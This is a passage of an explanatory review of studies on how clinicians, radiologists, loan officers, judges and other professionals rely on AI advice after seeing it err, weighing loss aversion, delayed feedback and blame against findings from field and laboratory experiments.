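A citation can look relevant without proving the answer, for example if it is about the right disease but doesn't address the question. When physicians thought a citation supported the AI's wrong answer, about two thirds of them gave up a right one. But Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations, so part of this association may have arisen because physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing judged its sources more generously.

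Under-reliance was the larger problem in these 219 decisions. Physicians rejected 61 of the AI's right answers and accepted 17 of its wrong ones. They were right 141 times, but would have been right 171 times if they had always followed the AI. Even when no citation seemed to support the advice, the AI was right in 50 cases and the physician in 25, so the lack of support was a reason for caution but not for rejecting the advice.

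Chanda and colleagues' physicians relied on the AI too little overall, but too much when its wrong answers looked well supported. This helps reconcile the findings of other studies. Wrong advice misled clinicians in some of them, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

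Loss aversion could produce a similar pattern. Suppose physicians take their first answer as the reference point, so that switching from a wrong answer to a right one is a gain and giving up a right answer is an equally large loss. Switching is then worthwhile if the odds that the AI, rather than the physician, is right exceed λ. Those odds were 121 to 23, or 5.3, when a citation seemed supportive, and 50 to 25, or 2.0, when none did. A physician who knew these odds would switch in both situations with a λ of 1, but only when a citation seemed supportive with a λ of 2.25, which is roughly what the physicians did.

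However, Chanda and colleagues did not measure λ, and the physicians didn't know these odds. They never learned whether any of the AI's answers were right, so they may have assumed that an answer without good sources was probably wrong. Without that feedback, the experiment also can't show how they would have used the citations after learning that the AI had made a mistake.

### What happens once clinicians know that the AI was wrong?

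In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation for each of 21 fictional patients. After each decision, they learned whether the recommendation had been right. They gained 10 points for accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, and lost 10 for doing the opposite.

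The AI's recommendations were right for the first four patients and wrong for the next two. It was wrong 11 times in all, so accepting every recommendation would have lost a participant points overall. Participants accepted 83.5% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones.

Knowing that the AI could fail did not make participants better at rejecting its later mistakes. On the fifth patient, before they knew of any error, 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted the wrong recommendation. The acceptance rate for the ten wrong recommendations that followed was 51%. The later mistakes may have been harder to spot, since each recommendation concerned a different patient, but there is no sign that participants generally relied on the AI less.

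Participants also kept accepting much of the AI's good advice. On the seventeenth patient, when the AI was right again after an error, 53 of 68 (78%) accepted its recommendation. That is only slightly below the average for all correct recommendations, even though participants had by then seen the AI fail repeatedly. They seem to have judged each recommendation mainly on how plausible it looked, rather than deciding once whether to use the AI.

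Trust ratings would have given a different impression. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.38 for the fourth patient to 3.56 for the fifth, when the AI made its first mistake. Participants gave the lower rating before learning that the AI was wrong, so the fall reflects doubts about that recommendation, not a reaction to a known error. By the last patient, average trust was 3.21 in that set and 4.32 in the other. The other set had different patients and a time limit, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

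These results may not apply to specialists. Most participants were nurses judging diagnoses, and they could only accept or reject the AI's answer. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with a study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied more on right advice than on wrong advice but mostly trusted their own judgment. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, participants with more than 10 years' experience also distinguished more sharply between right and wrong recommendations in their trust ratings. That analysis was exploratory and doesn't show that they rejected more of the wrong recommendations.

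The experiment also did not test the effect of an explanation, because participants learned only that the AI had been wrong, not why. It had no group whose AI made no errors, so it could not show how far reliance fell. Participants could lose points, but the researchers did not measure loss aversion (λ), and it is unclear whether the points were worth anything to participants.

The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites two studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an AI make errors, even though it was performing as well as expected. Given Choudhury and colleagues' results, this drop in trust does not necessarily mean that clinicians relied on the AI less.

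Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used several years of records to study radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The AI checked CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When it found a possible clot, radiologists saw an orange alert and an image with a heat map over the suspicious area. The data cover 117,063 scans, about half from before the AI was introduced.

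Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second, and the rate then stayed roughly level. They followed the AI more as they saw more of its findings, including some of its mistakes. If every false alarm had permanently reduced their reliance, the rejection rate should have risen as false alarms added up.

The fall in the rejection rate could be good or bad for patients. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the alerts were usually right, or they may have started examining them less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because the rejection rate compares the AI with the radiologist's report and not with an independent record of who was right. The average radiologist also appears in the data for only 1.7 years, so newcomers who were readier to accept the alerts could account for part of the fall.

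Some radiologists remained sceptical. The 5% who disagreed most with the AI's positive findings rejected at least 65% of them at the start, at least 30% by the second year and at least about 50% by the fifth. These may have been different people each year, and the figures don't link their scepticism to a particular error.

Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results but only 84% of its positive ones, mostly because clots are rare rather than because radiologists trust negative results more. Only about one scan in ten shows a clot, so two readers working independently would usually agree that a scan was clear. The two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common, with the AI alone finding a clot in 1.7% of all scans and the radiologist alone finding one in 1.6%.

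Radiologists who had lost confidence in the AI kept receiving its alerts and could still change their minds, unlike a car buyer who stops consulting an adviser. A hospital could use records like these to study directly whether reliance recovers. It would have to identify when radiologists learned of a false alarm or a missed clot, send a random half of them an explanation, and track how they responded to the next alerts.

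## Which conditions of laboratory games are missing in professional work?

A player in a typical laboratory game learns at once whether the AI adviser was right, wins or misses a small bonus, and is free to ignore the next advice. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and may have to defend the decision to a manager if the borrower doesn't. Some of these differences should make professionals slower to drop an adviser after an error, and others quicker. Blame matters most for the question about loss aversion because it can change what counts as a loss, and it could even lead the most loss-averse professionals to keep following an AI that has failed.

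### What changes at work

| In a typical game | In professional work | Likely effect on reliance after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Players get immediate feedback | Outcomes arrive late or never | Slower fall, but also slower recovery |
| There is a known right answer | Colleagues may disagree about what was right | Smaller fall, because fewer errors are beyond dispute |
| A mistake costs the player a small bonus | Harm falls on clients, patients or defendants, and blame on the professional | Either direction |
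| Everything happens in one session | People work with the adviser for months or years | More chance of recovery, if they keep using it |
| Players choose freely whether to follow the advice | Employers may require or restrict its use | Depends on the rule |
| The adviser follows a script | Employers update the model | Smaller fall, if people believe the update worked |
| Players have time to think | Workload is heavy | Smaller fall, because deciding alone takes longer |
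| Players are often novices | Professionals can fall back on their own expertise | Larger fall |
| Player and adviser see the same information | The professional knows things that the AI doesn't | Larger fall where that knowledge matters |

Few experiments have every feature in the left-hand column, and some jobs share several of them. An IT technician, for example, often finds out within minutes whether a repair worked.

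### Late feedback and disputed answers

Suppose a bank's AI adviser is right about 80 of 100 loan applications. The loan officers hear about all 20 errors, because somebody investigates them, but about only a quarter of the successes. They know of 20 errors and 20 successes, so the adviser seems to be right only half the time. Reliance could fall sharply even if none of the officers were loss-averse.

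Missing feedback can also keep people relying on a bad adviser. Judges, like the evaluators of new ventures, mostly see one kind of error. They may learn that a defendant released on wrong advice committed a crime, but they can't see what a detained defendant would have done if released. After a few failed releases, judges might stop following advice to release people but go on following advice to detain them. An explanation of one failed release would not reveal which advice to detain was wrong.

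The long-term evidence from courts does not show whether judges react like this. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac of risk scores for felony sentencing in Virginia. Higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. By contrast, the radiologists in the previous section rejected fewer of the AI's findings after the first year. The judges may have used the scores less because they thought young defendants deserved more leniency than the scores implied, rather than because of errors.

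College admissions may have no agreed right answer. Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers had built two models of similar accuracy that gave different scores to over 70% of applicants, and chose at random which model's score to show. On average, a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially.

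Officers who hardly respond to a score can't reduce their reliance on it much after an error. But the university offered the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, so the result may not apply to an adviser that recommends a decision. The officers' weak response to the score also isn't evidence of good judgment, because nobody can say which admissions decisions were right.

The two models also show why past errors can be a poor guide at work. They used the same method and the same information about applicants, and differed only in the historical data they were trained on. An employer who retrains a model may therefore get different advice on the same case. An error from last year may never recur, and staff who are given an explanation of it may look for a problem that no longer exists.

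### How blame moves the reference point

A player who follows bad advice loses a bonus. A salaried professional may lose nothing directly, while a client loses money or a defendant loses their freedom. The professional may then face a complaint, a disciplinary hearing or a lawsuit. The outcome often depends on whether they did what a competent colleague would have done, so accepted practice can replace the player's payoff as the reference point.

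Suppose a loan officer is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the AI is right in about 63% of the cases where the two disagree. The bank treats an error as unavoidable if the officer followed accepted practice. An officer who departs from accepted practice gets credit if the decision turns out well and equal blame if it turns out badly.

| Accepted practice | Departing from it means | Value with λ = 1 | Value with λ = 2.25 |
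|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's own judgment | Following the AI | 0.63 − 0.37 = +0.26 | 0.63 − 0.83 = −0.20 |
| The AI's recommendation | Overriding the AI | 0.37 − 0.63 = −0.26 | 0.37 − 1.42 = −1.05 |

The officer with a λ of 1 follows the AI at both banks because it is right more often. The officer with a λ of 2.25 does what is accepted at each bank, rejecting the AI at the first and following it at the second.

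Loss aversion also makes officers stop following the AI after fewer errors in the first bank and after more errors in the second. Suppose the officers start, like the user in the earlier example, as if they had seen the AI give 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones. In the first bank, an officer with a λ of 1.5 follows the AI at first but stops after one error, while an officer with a λ of 1 keeps following it. In the second bank, the officer with a λ of 1 overrides the AI after two errors in a row. The officer with a λ of 2.25 does so only after six, when their estimate of its accuracy has fallen to 50%.

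Concern for the client would give all these officers a reason to follow whichever judgment they thought more accurate, so the example applies only where fear of blame outweighs that concern. The example still shows that a high λ does not by itself predict who will abandon an AI at work.

Explaining an AI's failure can change how much a loan officer is blamed for following it, as well as what the officer believes about it. If the bank tells its staff that the AI misjudges self-employed applicants, an officer who then follows it on such an applicant can't claim ignorance. The same notice makes following the AI on other applicants somewhat easier to defend. Reliance could therefore fall for self-employed applicants and recover for the rest, even among officers who already knew about the problem.

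### When blame discourages reliance

Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, studied 154 IT support staff at a large Indian technology company. Most tried to resolve four help requests by hand and nearly identical versions of those four with a new tool. The tool listed likely solutions and carried out the one the worker picked. Its first suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but nobody told the workers this.

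Only workers with moderate experience resolved significantly more requests with the tool than by hand. The least experienced did worse with it, and the most experienced did about the same. Both groups often rejected correct suggestions, apparently for different reasons. Inexperienced workers tended to give up on harder requests, which took their colleagues about nine minutes longer to resolve than the ones they attempted. The requests that experienced workers gave up on took no longer than the others.

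In interviews, experienced workers said they feared causing damage elsewhere in the company's systems. One worried that a key server might go down and added, "An inexperienced employee will never think like that." They also complained that the tool showed only a short label for each solution, which was too little information to judge the solution. A fuller explanation of the advice might have helped if the label was the main problem, but if the problem was accountability, the company would have had to change who answers for a failed server.

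The experiment cannot show which mattered more, because Allen and Choudhury could not assign experience at random and the workers gave their reasons afterward. Irlenbusch suggests that experts in this position may be behaving rationally, since they are responsible for a system they don't fully control. Workers did not measurably change how they used the tool during the four-hour session, so the study provides little evidence about recovery after an error.

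Workers may also reject good advice to protect their reputations. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who forecast an uncertain outcome using private information and an algorithm's signal. Others judge a worker's ability partly by whether the worker follows the algorithm. Less skilled workers would forecast better by following it, but they sometimes override it to avoid looking less skilled. An explanation that convinces these workers the algorithm is accurate won't restore their reliance on it, because they weren't overriding it out of doubt about its accuracy.

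### When blame encourages reliance

The need to justify a decision can also make an algorithm more attractive. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked 410 online participants to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some had to decide whether to sell it, an operating decision. Others had to state its value on a loan application, a reporting decision because an outsider will examine the figure. Everyone then saw an estimate 6% below their own, from either an algorithm or an estate agent, and could revise their answer.

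When participants knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, they moved 53% of the way to its estimate if they were selling and 72% if they were applying for a loan. The loan applicants may have expected a loan officer to see an algorithm as objective. A supplementary experiment supports this, because people whose goal was to be objective favoured the algorithm over the agent more than people whose goal was to be accurate did.

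Other participants were told that the adviser was accurate 90% of the time. This raised the weight they gave to the algorithm from 0.53 to 0.65 when they were selling, but made no clear difference on the loan application (0.72 without the figure, 0.70 with it). The same figure raised the weight given to the estate agent's advice on the loan application from 0.58 to 0.79. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the 10% of cases in which an algorithm fails. The evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test). A stated error rate is also much less vivid than an error that has just cost somebody money.

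The pressure in this experiment was also mild. Participants earned $1, and no loan officer would read their figures. They rated their concern about justifying the advice at 3.82 out of 7 for the loan application and 3.44 for the sale. A finance director who signs a company's accounts is under far more pressure, and it isn't obvious that this would have the same effect.

If other people blame a machine for a failure, following it may also protect the user. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people who had delegated a task to a machine were treated more leniently after a bad outcome if the machine had failed. Delegating to another person did not bring a comparable benefit. In experiments by Hüholt and Szech with real consequences for donations, participants delegated moral choices to an AI more often than to a human. People who use an AI to avoid blame might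 keep using it after many errors, as long as others continue to accept the excuse.

An AI's advice can also gain authority when a professional presents it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment at two branches of a German savings bank. The 130 customers in the analysis decided whether to invest money from the researchers in each of ten real personal loans. They decided again after receiving advice from an AI, from a banker who had worked with the AI, or from that banker with no mention of the AI.

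Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from the banker and the AI than when it came from the AI alone. The difference was 21.3 points for riskier loans and 9.4 points for safer ones, though the smaller difference could be due to chance. Whether the bank mentioned the AI alongside the banker made no significant difference.

The bankers had not made the advice significantly more accurate. Yang and colleagues' online follow-up experiment suggests that customers felt more emotional trust in an adviser when a banker was involved, but it provided no evidence that they expected better advice. Emotional trust might survive an AI error that would otherwise drive customers away, but customers in the field experiment had not seen the AI fail. They were also deciding for themselves, so the result applies to a professional's clients rather than to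 the professional's own reliance.

### Imagined stakes and real ones

Researchers often study serious decisions by asking people to imagine them. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) had 143 German students play a businessperson choosing whether an algorithm or a human expert would carry out a service. The algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the expert 60%, the same odds that Bizer and colleagues used in their framing experiment. A success earned the student €4. For some students the service was driving passengers, reading MRI scans or assessing criminal case files. For the others it was matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather.

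Of the students with a serious task, 50.7% chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8% of those with a trivial one (p = 0.014). When students rated the seriousness of their task from 0 to 10, each additional point was associated with a 3.9-percentage-point lower probability of choosing the algorithm (plausible range 0.5 to 7.3). Filiz and colleagues call this a tragedy because people avoid the better option where failure does the most harm.

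The tasks differed in more than seriousness. Weather forecasting already depends heavily on computers, so students may have found a 70% success rate more believable there than for a self-driving car. A cleaner test would vary the seriousness of a single task, for example by comparing scans for a deadly disease with scans for a minor one.

Even then, the stakes would be imaginary. Choosing the human reduced a student's expected bonus from €2.80 to €2.40, whether the task was reading scans or picking recipes. Acting on a feeling that doctors ought to read scans therefore cost a student an average of 40 cents. In a real hospital with the same odds, the choice would mean ten more misread scans in every hundred, and a manager who knew this might well choose the algorithm despite sharing that feeling. But the manager would also be held responsible for the algorithm's failures, which no student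 was. Real stakes could therefore weaken the effect or strengthen it, and we can't tell which from the students' choices.

Laboratory payments may also make people more willing to follow a good adviser than they would be at work. Irlenbusch cites an experiment by Greiner and colleagues in which people relied on algorithmic advice more when their pay depended on performance than when it was fixed. Many professionals earn a fixed salary, so they may have less reason than laboratory players to return to an accurate AI after an error.

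### A real failure in child protection

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a fault in a system that professionals used every day. Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that showed a risk score from 1 to 20. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation in the highest-risk cases.

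The tool sometimes failed to load parts of a family's history and treated the missing figures as zeros. Most of the resulting scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the tool had marked as needing approval to drop, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of cases whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

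Staff could have produced these results without noticing the fault, because they heard the calls and could open the county's records themselves. An alarming call could lead to an investigation whatever the score. The study therefore shows how other information limits the damage from wrong advice. It does not show how people react once they know that advice was wrong, because the staff apparently did not know about the fault at the time and nobody sent them an explanation.

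The tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the figures behind each score might have exposed the fault, since staff could have seen a zero where the records listed several earlier reports. But staff who saw the figures might also have decided not to open the records. It may have helped that staff had learned to do the job without the tool, and new recruits might not have the same habit of checking.

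The approval rule affected behaviour too. Before the tool arrived, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have met the correct approval threshold, and afterwards 71%. A rule like this could keep reliance high after a known error, even if staff thought less of the tool. It would also help staff learn, because each investigation lets the county find out whether the family needed help. A rule that banned the tool after its first failure would stop staff from seeing its later successes.

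### Workload, experience and what the AI doesn't know

Heavy workloads may lead people to rely on an AI again before their opinion of it has changed. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites research by Snyder and colleagues that found people rely on algorithms when they have to decide quickly. People under that pressure also have little time to use an explanation of the AI's failure. Hotline staff, for example, could check a suspicious zero against the records only if the next call could wait.

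Experience does not always make people resist advice. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work* reports a large randomised experiment on a tool that helped workers for the grocery platform Instacart find products in shops. The tool improved their efficiency by 3.29% and the quality of their work by 3.83%, and more experienced workers gained more. A worker who follows a wrong direction sees the mistake at the shelf and loses perhaps a minute. For experienced IT staff, accepting a bad suggestion had much worse consequences, which may be why experience made them resist advice.

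Professionals also compare advice with what they have seen for themselves. *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*, a large field study, examined an algorithm that recommended where drivers should go. Drivers followed it less when its recommendation conflicted with their own experience of that place and time, or with what other drivers were doing. Algorithms that serve a whole platform can recommend something bad for an individual driver, who may count that as an error even though the system worked as intended.

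People have good reason to depart from an AI's advice when they have knowledge that the AI lacks. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial of algorithm-assisted advising at Georgia State University, where advisers appear to have used such knowledge to target about two thirds of their interventions. According to Irlenbusch, people improved lending decisions by correcting bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information about the borrower.

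But discretion can also make decisions worse. Lee and colleagues recount that after Kentucky introduced bail recommendations based on risk scores, judges overrode them in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Irlenbusch describes a study of teacher recruitment in Ghana in which a fully automated system outperformed human evaluators with AI advice, because the evaluators ignored the advice. When staff reject an AI after an error, their employer therefore can't assume that they are protecting anyone from its next error.

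### What the laboratory can isolate

These field studies are more realistic than games, but it is harder to tell what caused their results. The company Allen and Choudhury studied gave different requests to staff at different levels, so the researchers needed additional analyses to rule out request difficulty as an explanation. At the bank Yang and colleagues studied, the AI and the bankers gave different advice on six of the ten loans, and only some customers learned how accurate their adviser was. The researchers had to run an online study to give everyone the same advice and accuracy figure.

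Ethics also limits what researchers can do in the field. Lee and colleagues say they could not deliberately show admissions officers an unfavourable score for some applicants, so they used two equally good models. De-Arteaga and colleagues had to use an accidental fault in a child-protection tool, because nobody could justify breaking one to see which staff would rely on it again. In a laboratory, researchers can show everyone the same error and choose at random who gets an explanation.

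This helps explain why laboratory work is so common. Of the 39 papers in a *Management Science* special issue on people and algorithms, 14 used experiments with incentives and 8 used field experiments, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*.

Irlenbusch treats laboratory results as evidence about mechanisms and doubts that effect sizes carry over to other settings. That seems right for loss aversion. A game that measures λ and randomly assigns explanations could show whether loss aversion can affect the recovery of reliance, but a hospital or bank could not use the result to predict how many of its staff would resume relying on the AI.

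Researchers can also add the missing conditions to laboratory studies one at a time. They could recruit loan officers, measure their loss aversion (λ), and have them explain any costly mistake to a senior colleague. The accepted practice would be to follow the AI for a random half of the officers and to use their own judgment for the rest. If blame moves the reference point, the more loss-averse officers should keep using the AI longer after an error in the first group and stop using it sooner in the second. If λ predicted the same reaction in both groups, the officers would probably still be judging results by their own payoff, much as players in laboratory games do.
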